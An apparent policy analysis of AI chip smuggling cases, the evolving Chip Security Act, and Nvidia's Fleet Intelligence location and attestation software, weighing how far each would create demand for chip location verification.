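An earlier prosecution in Singapore may have had more to do with the original demand than the Super Micro indictment. In early 2025, Singapore officials raided more than 20 locations and charged three men with fraud over servers officially bound for Malaysia. CNAS gives the value as $390 million. Reuters mentioned the charges when it reported that Representative Bill Foster was preparing a bill to require location verification. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi called the technology "one creative solution we should explore" to stop the smuggling. The Singapore case came before Foster's proposal and the Super Micro indictment came long after it, but the Reuters report does not show that the Singapore case gave him the idea.

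A timing check would suit the kind of diversion that the Singapore authorities suspected, because it would only have to show whether a chip was in Malaysia or China. It could also help identify those responsible. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggling often involves a shell company that disappears after re-exporting the chips. If officials knew which chips had failed to report, they could trace those chips back to the last seller they could still question.

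### Megaspeed and the missing chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company, founded in 2023, with data centres in Malaysia. Cotton and Huizenga describe it as a spin-off from a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Epoch AI thinks Megaspeed is probably not the "Company-1" in the Super Micro indictment.

Much of the suspicion about Megaspeed comes from the gap between the number of chips it reportedly imported and the number Nvidia found at its sites. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia surveyed the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 or so might be in China, or they might have been in storage or at a site the survey missed. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none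 of them.

The government began investigating Megaspeed well before the case became widely known. According to the joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

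The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Commerce Department paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), and no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November. Commerce had not added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

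Location checks might have helped more here than in the Super Micro case, because the central dispute is about how many chips are where they should be. Chips running in a Malaysian data centre have power and a network connection, so they could report their location regularly. Officials would have had a list of the chips that had never reported, and could have asked Megaspeed to produce them. Instead, the Commerce Department was still requesting sales records from Nvidia in the year after it opened its investigation.

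Megaspeed would still have had to let the messages through its firewall. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told senators that Nvidia had come away from inspections with the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in some of the boxes (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A company that resists a physical inspection might block electronic checks too. A refusal would give officials grounds to halt further sales, but they still would not know where the chips had gone.

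Location checks could help settle whether 50,000 chips are missing, but even a complete list of locations would not show who was using the chips that stayed in Malaysia. This objection to location tracking, which Tech Policy Press also raises, is strong for a cloud company such as Megaspeed. Only customer records or checks on the computing itself could show who rented those chips.

### Huang's resignation, return and testimony

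Press reports in the second week of November 2026 brought the Megaspeed inquiry to wide public attention. The reports also concerned a personal relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of connections to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia announced his reinstatement on 23 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026).

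The relationship matters to chip policy because it made export compliance a concern for Nvidia's board and for Congress. In its announcement, Nvidia said that input from senior US officials had left the board confident that Huang posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors was still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board had also set up a committee on national security and export control and was looking for a chief compliance officer.

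House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, at a committee appearance, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He now said it was happening after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers.

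In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but acknowledged that recent reports had raised further questions. He also denied giving Alice Huang any confidential information. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Department of Justice official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

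Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a conventional measure that created no demand for location technology. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's House interview and three days before the Senate hearing, it announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. At the hearing, Huang presented the software as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but warned that some customers and countries might not accept it. Nvidia cited smuggling and diversion in general, and the remote-access rule had also just taken effect. It is therefore impossible to tell from the dates alone how much Megaspeed, the rule and the hearings each contributed to the decision, though together they are a plausible cause.

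The government's response put more weight on punishment. The joint statement on Megaspeed praises the investigators and says that export-control penalties have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but it does not call for location checks. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate committee, accused the Commerce Department of clearing Nvidia's exports and said it had reportedly muzzled the Megaspeed investigators. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

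Scott and Warren both connected the affair to legislation. In the transcript *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Scott told Huang that several members had export-control bills that should be part of the annual defence act, and said he hoped Huang would support some of them. Warren accused Huang of having lobbied successfully against export-control provisions in the previous year's defence bill, and said lawmakers were working to pass such bills this year. Both cited Megaspeed directly, but they were discussing export controls in general, including limits on which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Their remarks show that the affair increased pressure for a new law, but not whether that law would require location checks.

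## The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the one export-control measure Scott and Warren want in this year's defence bill that deals with chips after they leave the United States. Its sponsors originally wanted every exported AI chip to have a way to verify its location. They have since rewritten the bill so that inspections or a company's signed statement could also satisfy it. Congress could therefore pass the Act without creating any demand for verification technology in the chips.

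### The bill as introduced

Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025 (Huizenga, Foster and colleagues, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton's companion bill had ten cosponsors by the end of February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

The original text of Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers chips in export class 3A090, computers in class 4A090, and products in closely related or successor classes. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require these products to be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before they are exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country.

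The bill defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly, to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, so it did not prescribe timed signals. However, before a chip left the country, it had to have a mechanism that verified its location, which suggests something in the chip or its firmware. Commerce could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. This protected companies from requirements they could not meet, but it also meant that the first requirement would create demand for existing methods rather than for research.

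The 180-day deadline also applied to a reporting rule. Anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export the chips would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering. Sellers are already liable for diversions they know about, and the bill would have added a duty to report them.

The most ambitious part was a study, due within a year. Commerce would examine ways to prevent tampering, verify workloads (check what a chip is computing), and change how a chip works if someone has acquired it illegally. For each method, it would estimate the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, the risk of new security weaknesses, and how much smugglers would have to spend to defeat the method on a large scale. If Commerce judged any of these methods appropriate, it would have to make them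 mandatory within two years of finishing the study.

This clause matters most for international verification, where location checks alone may not be enough. It could have led to a legal requirement for workload verification about three years after enactment, though Commerce could have prevented this by finding that no method was appropriate.

Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. The bill allowed this but did not require it, and later versions did not change that. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, thinks the record should be compulsory, because it would help current enforcement and could later help to verify a treaty. (Rehman notes that she has no legal training, but her post quotes the later text at length.)

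Before the bill's introduction, Foster told Reuters that he also planned to require that chips not start up unless they were properly licensed. The bill includes that idea only as a topic for study. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he intends to propose a stricter law in the new year, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect.

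### How the sponsors changed it

The most important change came within two months, when the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text dated 15 July, changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". The new wording can cover inspectors' visits, which the old wording could not. The draft also listed mechanisms that would count, including on-site audits, certifications by American companies and timed signals to a landmark server.

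That draft still required the mechanisms to verify location, but the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42–0 in March 2026 did not. Rehman quotes the committee's text as calling for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a further revision dated 28 June, defines these destinations as countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce names.

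| Provision | Introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must verify | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a country of concern | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a country of concern |
| Are on-site audits listed as a mechanism? | No | Yes | Yes |
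| Reports to BIS | Required when a licence holder has credible information of diversion or tampering | Required when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is undiverted | Commerce may require them |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| If Commerce finds a stronger mechanism appropriate | It must require it | It may require it | It may require it |

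Most of these changes weakened the bill, but the committee's reporting rule was tougher than the original. The May 2025 text required a licence holder to report only if it had credible information that something was wrong. The committee's version required a report to BIS even without such information, if a chip stopped responding and the people responsible could not fix the problem in a reasonable time. This suits timing checks well. The June amendment then made the reporting requirement an optional part of the final rule by changing "includes" to "may include".

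The amendment also gives Commerce more control over how much the law requires. The committee's version applied "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version applies only as far as it is consistent with recommendations that Commerce must send to Congress within 210 days of enactment, so Commerce can limit the mandate by recommending modest measures.

The list of methods to study no longer includes workload verification or changing how an illegally acquired chip works, but it still includes tamper prevention. Commerce could study workload verification under a clause that covers "any other method" it considers appropriate, but it does not have to. The amendment adds that the law does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a lock that stops a chip from working outside a set area, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The amendment also excludes chips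 inside the United States.

Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. This is plausible, but she gives no evidence. The timing shows that the Super Micro indictment made the bill more urgent without making it stricter. The sponsors accepted audits as an alternative eight months before the indictment, kept them in the committee's version a week after it, and loosened the text again three months later.

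### What would satisfy the mandate

The June amendment lists four kinds of acceptable mechanism:

1. Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the customer's approved site.
2. Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, made by an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable.
3. Timed signals to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
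4. Any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone illegally to a country of concern.

The bill's "attestations" are signed statements that a company makes about chips it controls, not cryptographic proofs of a chip's identity. To qualify, the company must certify that it has continuous and secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal.

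The committee's version was similar. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. Press accounts that call the bill a tracking mandate therefore describe only one way of complying with it.

Commerce would decide which mechanisms to accept, and the June text lets it set different requirements for different regions and companies. Suppose Nvidia's chips go to two data centres in Malaysia, one belonging to an American cloud company and the other to a local neocloud. The American company could sign a statement every few months without changing its machines. The neocloud could do the same only if Commerce had judged it reliable. Otherwise it would need audits, timed signals or another approved method.

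The effect on demand depends on what Commerce asks of the neocloud and others like it:

- If Commerce requires timed signals from everyone, Nvidia, AMD and other chip designers will have to supply firmware for every covered product, and someone will have to run landmark servers near most foreign data centres. This reading creates the most demand. It is also the least likely, because the bill names several alternatives and Commerce's own remote-access rule treats companies with American headquarters more leniently.
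- If Commerce requires timed signals only in risky countries or from risky customers, the landmark network could be smaller. The designers would still have to write and maintain the firmware, and having done so for South-East Asia they could use it elsewhere at little extra cost. Most of the demand for development would survive.
- If Commerce accepts audits from everyone, the money will go mainly to auditors. Chip designers might supply attestation so that an auditor can tell a working server from a dummy, but no one would have to build a timing network.
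- If Commerce lets each exporter choose, cost will decide. A landmark network would be cheap for a supplier with customers in dozens of countries, who would otherwise pay people to visit all of them. A supplier with two or three foreign customers might find visits cheaper.

Rehman points out that the bill's "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them. An audit as weak as those in the Super Micro case could satisfy the bill's wording, although Commerce could write a rule requiring surprise visits and working equipment.

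The requirement would apply to future exports and transfers. Chips already abroad seem to be covered only if someone re-exports them or transfers them to a new user, so a chip that a customer bought in 2025 and kept might never need a mechanism. Commerce could still demand records about that chip under the June amendment, which would give the department this power over anyone involved in designing, selling, distributing or guarding exported chips. The original bill gave the department that power only over licence holders.

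### Who would bear the cost

The bill directs Commerce to support research on verification technology where necessary and to develop incentives for companies to adopt better mechanisms, but the June amendment authorises no funds for either.

CBO estimated that the act would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The money would cover the equivalent of ten full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. Congress would have to appropriate it separately. The estimate does not include landmark servers. Its total is about $2.4 million a year, slightly less than the low end of Avellar and Grunewald's estimate for landmark servers alone.

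Private companies would bear the cost of any tools, which CBO did not estimate. It concluded that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold in a law on federal mandates, but this covers only companies that need no licence and would have to give Commerce information on request. CBO does not count a new condition on an export licence as a mandate, because no exporter has a right to a licence, so its conclusion is not evidence that location checks would be cheap.

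Private funding need not weaken demand. A chip designer that cannot export without a mechanism will pay for one, and the cost is small compared with the sales at stake. But the designer has a reason to buy the cheapest mechanism Commerce will accept rather than pay for the extra security that a treaty might need.

### From the committee to the defence bill

Supporters of the Act considered attaching it to a larger bill long before the committee vote. In 2025 its House sponsor drafted a version for an earlier House bill (Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025)). The June 2026 text was his proposed amendment to the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, which makes it attractive to sponsors of measures that might never get a vote of their own.

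By mid-July lawmakers were moving to add three export-control bills to the NDAA, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of machines that make advanced chips. The third, the Chip Security Act, is the only one that would check where exported chips are.

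By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Negotiations over a common text followed. Some conservatives wanted to keep the chip measures out. On 17 November, Tiahrt argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that a bill without such additions would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

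Jensen Huang's resignation and return made that position harder to defend. Lawmakers from both parties criticised his reinstatement, and several said it made tighter controls on chip exports more urgent (The Next Web's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*). Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described growing anger with Nvidia in both parties.

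The Senate version of the Chip Security Act had gone to the Banking Committee and never received a recorded vote, so Scott, the committee's chairman, had strong influence over its future. He first signalled support for the package on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve them.

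As of 4 December, Congress had not published the final defence bill, which Bloomberg expected within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it. The Act's chances are now very good, but its content is less certain. Faisal describes it as a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the alternatives to tracking have survived. Warren described the aim at the hearing as tagging any chip that leaves the country to show which country it goes to. If the final text resembles the June amendment, it will not guarantee such tagging.

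Under the June deadlines, if the bill were enacted in late December 2026, Commerce would have to give Congress its recommendations by about July 2027 and a proposed rule by about September. The requirement itself would take effect by December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until the end of 2030, if ever. Commerce could act sooner than these deadlines require. Rehman, who fears that advanced AI could bring catastrophe before then, considers the delay one of the bill's worst faults.

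### The White House position

The Trump administration has supported location verification since July 2025, when its AI Action Plan recommended export controls that would verify where advanced chips are, according to the legislative news service Legis1. Foster welcomed the recommendation as closely aligned with his bill, and the House select committee on China presented the bill as a way to carry out the plan.

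The administration's support has gone little further. Legis1 found no formal statement of its position on the bill, even after the committee's vote, and Commerce has still not required location checks under its existing powers. Faisal recounts that the White House backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove another chip-export measure, the Gain AI Act, in the previous year's defence-bill negotiations. That measure had a different purpose, but the episode shows that the administration's concern about smuggling does not always outweigh its concern for Nvidia's business.

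The administration's view of location verification matters more under the Chip Security Act than it would under a law with fixed requirements, because Commerce would recommend the mechanisms, write the rule, decide which companies were reliable enough to vouch for themselves, and choose whether to require anything stronger later. An administration that liked location verification could use the Act to build a large market for it, while one that disliked it could accept inventories and signed statements and still comply with the law.

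### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review interview published on 12 November, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures.

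Foster's account has limits. He is a sponsor of the bill, and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the conversation. Foster also said he had not asked the company why it did not adopt such tools voluntarily.

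Other evidence supports his basic point. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. The H100 demonstration and Petrie's estimate that Nvidia would need only a firmware update also support it. Nvidia's later decision to make its own monitoring software compulsory for foreign neoclouds makes it hard to argue that location checks are impossible.

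The trade group's objection that the technology is "new" and "untested" is better supported. A demonstration on an H100 does not test a network that would have to monitor many chips and handle false alarms from honest owners. But this is an argument for a trial period or a gradual start, which the longer deadlines and regional variation in the current text would allow. The objection is also weaker now because the current bill requires only feasible techniques and accepts audits, which companies already know how to do.

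Legis1 sees little corporate opposition to the bill, citing the range of companies involved, including Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Google. But its list of companies that lobbied doesn't show which side they were on. Shortly before the committee's vote, Tom's Hardware described Nvidia as opposed to such measures. The same article quotes a reply from Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who compared chips with Amazon packages and saw no reason to track the chips less carefully. The comparison works as an argument about priorities, but Amazon's drivers cooperate with tracking, while a smuggler will try to hide a chip.

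### New security weaknesses

A location check could make chips less secure. Covered chips of the same type would run the same signing firmware and exchange messages with servers outside their data centres, so an attacker who found a flaw in that firmware could threaten many customers at once. If Commerce kept a full record of exported chips, foreign intelligence services would have a strong reason to steal it, because it would show where the world's most powerful computers were and who was using them.

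The security risk depends on what the firmware can do. Firmware that only signs and returns a landmark server's number gives an attacker far less to exploit than firmware that can disable the chip remotely, which an attacker could use to shut down a data centre. The original bill did not require remote disabling, but it asked Commerce to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, and Commerce would have had to require any method it found appropriate. The current text removes that risk by omitting the subject from the study and stating that the law does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch.

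The original timetable had a related flaw, in that Commerce had to impose location verification within 180 days, but the study of new vulnerabilities was due after a year and covered only additional mechanisms. The June amendment puts consultation with cybersecurity experts before the first requirement. This justifies some of the delay that Rehman criticises, but hardly justifies waiting until 2030 for stronger mechanisms.

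The wording on security has become slightly weaker in another way. The July 2025 draft said that nothing in the Act directed Commerce to require a mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The June 2026 version changes this to "meaningfully undermine". Almost any new connection adds some risk, so the extra word may have been necessary to allow timed signals.

### Lost sales

Foreign customers might buy fewer American chips if they disliked the checks built into them. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept Nvidia's location software, and a government with strict laws against sending data abroad could object to a chip that reports to a foreign server. The June amendment requires Commerce to propose ways of applying the rule in such countries. Commerce could propose audits or signed statements instead, which would reduce demand for verification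 technology without reducing chip sales.

Unlike the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act would not itself ban any sale. Its effect on revenue depends on whether buyers have a good alternative, and few currently do. In an action alert of 3 March, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) quoted Chris McGuire, a former US official, who said the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected the gap to reach seventeen times by 2027. The group used the figures to explain why China resorts to smuggling, but a gap that large probably also means that few customers would give up Nvidia's best chips to avoid a location check. The argument is weaker for buyers who could use a larger number of less powerful chips instead.

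The sponsors also claim that the checks could increase sales, because the United States might approve larger and faster shipments to friendly countries if officials could confirm that chips stayed in their authorized locations. The June amendment requires Commerce to report on possible relaxations of this kind but not to grant any. If licensing delays did become shorter, foreign buyers would have their own reason to want verification, which a mandate alone does not give them.

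If sales did suffer, Commerce could waive any of the Act's requirements. It would first have to conclude that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export-control powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions would give a company that invested in location technology to comply with the Act some protection against a sudden waiver, but less if Commerce decided to accept audits instead in the next revision of its rule.

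## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

While Congress decides what will satisfy the Chip Security Act, Nvidia has begun requiring neoclouds outside the United States to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. No law, licence condition or treaty obliged it to do so. Nvidia had commercial reasons to build most of the service, but it may have made the service compulsory for other reasons.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

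Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech* (2025) made the location feature public on 10 December 2025. Nvidia had demonstrated it only in private. A spokesperson said the software would monitor a fleet's "health, integrity, and inventory", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs*, but the company did not formally confirm that the software could locate chips.

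Nvidia said in its announcement that month that the service was optional and that its chips contained no kill switches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described the location feature as a possible deterrent to smuggling but noted that customers had to opt in, which a smuggler would have no reason to do.

By 3 March 2026, Nvidia had published the source code of the program that runs on customers' servers. The general release followed in May. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) described the service as a free way to monitor the health and integrity of large fleets.

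Nvidia then began to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory, starting in South-East Asia. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Nvidia had also told data-centre partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to an *FT* report relayed on 3 November by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Later that month it told Dell, Super Micro and other server builders to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a report relayed by Morales (2026) in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. These are four of the five countries singled out in the remote-access rule.

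On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it was extending the Fleet Intelligence requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States as part of a wider compliance programme. It will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery and will apply the remote-access rule worldwide. It supports legislation to give that rule a firmer legal basis. A new chief compliance officer will report to the chief executive and the board, and a new vice-president will lead a national-security team. Martin reports that the team will test the security risks of Nvidia's products, services and customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, relays Bloomberg's view that the programme departs from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

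### What the software does

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrols it with a token from Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the server then appears on an online dashboard within about five minutes. The agent reads the chips' power use, temperature, activity, memory and errors, as well as information about the rest of the server, and sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent cannot change the server's settings. It should use less than 1 per cent of the server's processor capacity, so running it places little burden on an honest customer.

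The inventory report is the most useful output for export enforcement. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* shows that it can list serial numbers, internet addresses, cities, countries and map coordinates. It can also give the date each machine enrolled, the date of any removal, and the result of the latest attestation check.

The attestation check works like this:

1. The agent asks the chip for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
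2. The chip signs the measurements, using certificates that trace back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. The service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

Fleet Intelligence repeats the check daily, or whenever the customer asks. A pass shows that the server contains a genuine Nvidia chip with firmware that Nvidia recognises, but it does not show where the server is.

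The location estimate comes from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* says the result indicates which country a chip is in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) lists communication delay among the signals used by the system Nvidia has now made compulsory.

Nvidia's technical documentation gives less detail on how the location estimate works. *Get inventory report* defines fields for latitude and longitude but not for a margin of error. Its sample entry gives coordinates to four decimal places, which implies a precision of about 11 metres. Timing over the public internet cannot locate a chip nearly that precisely, so an auditor should take the coordinates to indicate a much larger area.

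How well the method works against smugglers depends on whether Nvidia times a reply signed by the chip. Suppose someone runs a chip in Shenzhen but sends its traffic through a rented server in Johor, Malaysia. If Nvidia times the chip's signed reply, the signal has to travel on to Shenzhen and back, and the delay will be too long to confirm that the chip is in Malaysia. If Nvidia times only its connection to the agent, a modified agent in Johor could answer at once and forward the signed evidence from Shenzhen a moment later. In describing the attestation check, Nvidia mentions the signature and the comparison of measurements but not timing.

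Attestation also covers only the newer chips:

| Chip generation | Monitoring and inventory | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (such as the A100) and Ada Lovelace (such as the L40S) | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper (such as the H100 and H200) | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

Even on the newer chips, the check works only when the machine is not in confidential-computing mode, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*. (Confidential computing protects a customer's data from the cloud company while the chip is processing it.)

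The gap in Hopper coverage matters because H100s appear in several of the known smuggling cases, and the H200 is the chip the US government is now considering licensing for China. Fleet Intelligence can record an H200's serial number, but it relies on software under the customer's control to report that number correctly. A dishonest customer could alter the open-source agent to send the serial number of a chip that is no longer on site. This would be much harder with a Blackwell chip, because the customer would also need a valid signature from the missing chip.

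### What the customer, Nvidia and BIS can see

The customer sees the most, through a dashboard that maps the whole fleet and shows each machine's condition and any warnings. The customer can group machines into "compute zones", which are meant to represent physical sites. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, part of the agent's manual, the customer can choose the zone's name at enrolment, so the name is not independent evidence of location. The inventory lists the estimated city and country separately.

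Nvidia runs the service, so it receives whatever the agents send. It uses anonymous fault data to develop models that predict failures, but to detect diversion it would have to match named customers' machines with its sales records. Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, and the Megaspeed investigation has already lasted more than a year.

BIS has a more limited view of a customer's chips. Nvidia's announcement describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". The customer can download an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature and give it to the agency. Nvidia's *Reports* explains that anyone can use a free program to check that Nvidia's service produced the report and that nobody has changed it since.

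The signature does not prove that the report is complete. Customers can limit a report to particular groups of machines or a particular period, and machines that never enrolled will not appear in any report. Suppose a neocloud has bought 4,000 chips and gives BIS a signed report listing 3,200. The signature is valid, and BIS will notice the other 800 only if it compares the report with export filings or sales records. Nvidia also does not publish the signatures in a public log, so BIS has no log in which to check whether the customer generated a longer report.

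The inventory makes it harder to remove a machine without leaving a trace. If a customer deletes a server from the dashboard, the report can still list it with its removal date, so an auditor could ask where the server went.

Like other location checks, the inventory does not show who is renting the chips, which limits its usefulness for a requirement aimed at neoclouds. Nvidia would also need customer checks to comply with the remote-access rule.

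### How much it covers

Nvidia puts the current coverage of Fleet Intelligence at more than 100,000 data-centre chips. An exact percentage would require a reliable count of all Nvidia's data-centre chips in use, but two fleets are enough to set a rough ceiling. Nvidia's own DGX Cloud service has "hundreds of thousands" of chips, which means at least 200,000. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 by November 2025. If Nvidia had never supplied anyone else, and Fleet Intelligence covered exactly 100,000 chips, its share would be:

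100,000 ÷ (200,000 + 136,000) = about 30 per cent

The true share must be far lower, probably no more than a few per cent, because this calculation leaves out most of the chips at the big American cloud companies and AI developers.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers sent 466,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025, roughly five for every chip that Fleet Intelligence monitors. Its users include American operators such as Lambda, a cloud company that tested it before the general release, and their chips are not the ones that most worry export officials.

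Coverage should grow as foreign neoclouds comply, but which chips join matters more for enforcement than how many. A few thousand chips from companies that Nvidia or BIS already had reason to doubt would do more to expose smuggling than a hundred thousand from well-run data centres.

### Commercial demand and export pressure

Until autumn 2026, Fleet Intelligence looked like a product built purely for commercial reasons. Nvidia offered it to customers everywhere, concentrated on features that keep machines running, and let customers decide whether to use it. AI chips are expensive, and a fault or an overheating server can waste a lot of computing time. Lambda's chief scientific officer praised the software for catching failures and early warning signs. Most of the changes listed in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, the release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.9, concern alerts, charts and error messages,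 which would be of little use to an export official.

Attestation also has a commercial market. A bank that rents chips for confidential computing wants proof that they are genuine and unaltered before it sends them any secrets. Intel's *GPU attestation* describes an existing arrangement that lets the customer check both an Intel-based server and its Nvidia chip. Nvidia confirms that Fleet Intelligence reuses technology from this market, as we would expect if the market explains why Nvidia developed attestation. Export enforcement gave the company another use for attestation but was not needed to fund its development. The lack of attestation for Hopper also suggests that smuggling did not drive the original design, since a tool built mainly to catch smugglers would have had good reason to start with the H100.

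The delay-based location estimate is harder to explain commercially. A data-centre operator already knows where its sites are, so it can map them without timing messages. The estimate is mainly useful to someone who doubts the operator's word. Reuters reported on it almost seven months after the sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act, and five months after the White House recommended location verification. Those dates are consistent with Nvidia responding to political pressure, although they do not show when its engineers began work.

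If export pressure were behind the software, Nvidia would also be expected to require it for the customers that worry the government, and in November 2026 it did. Nvidia began with South-East Asia, extended the requirement to foreign neoclouds, and gave smuggling and diversion as its reason. This pattern is very hard to explain without export controls, because a broken chip costs its owner as much in Texas as in Malaysia, and a company interested only in maintenance would have no reason to require the software abroad and leave it optional at home.

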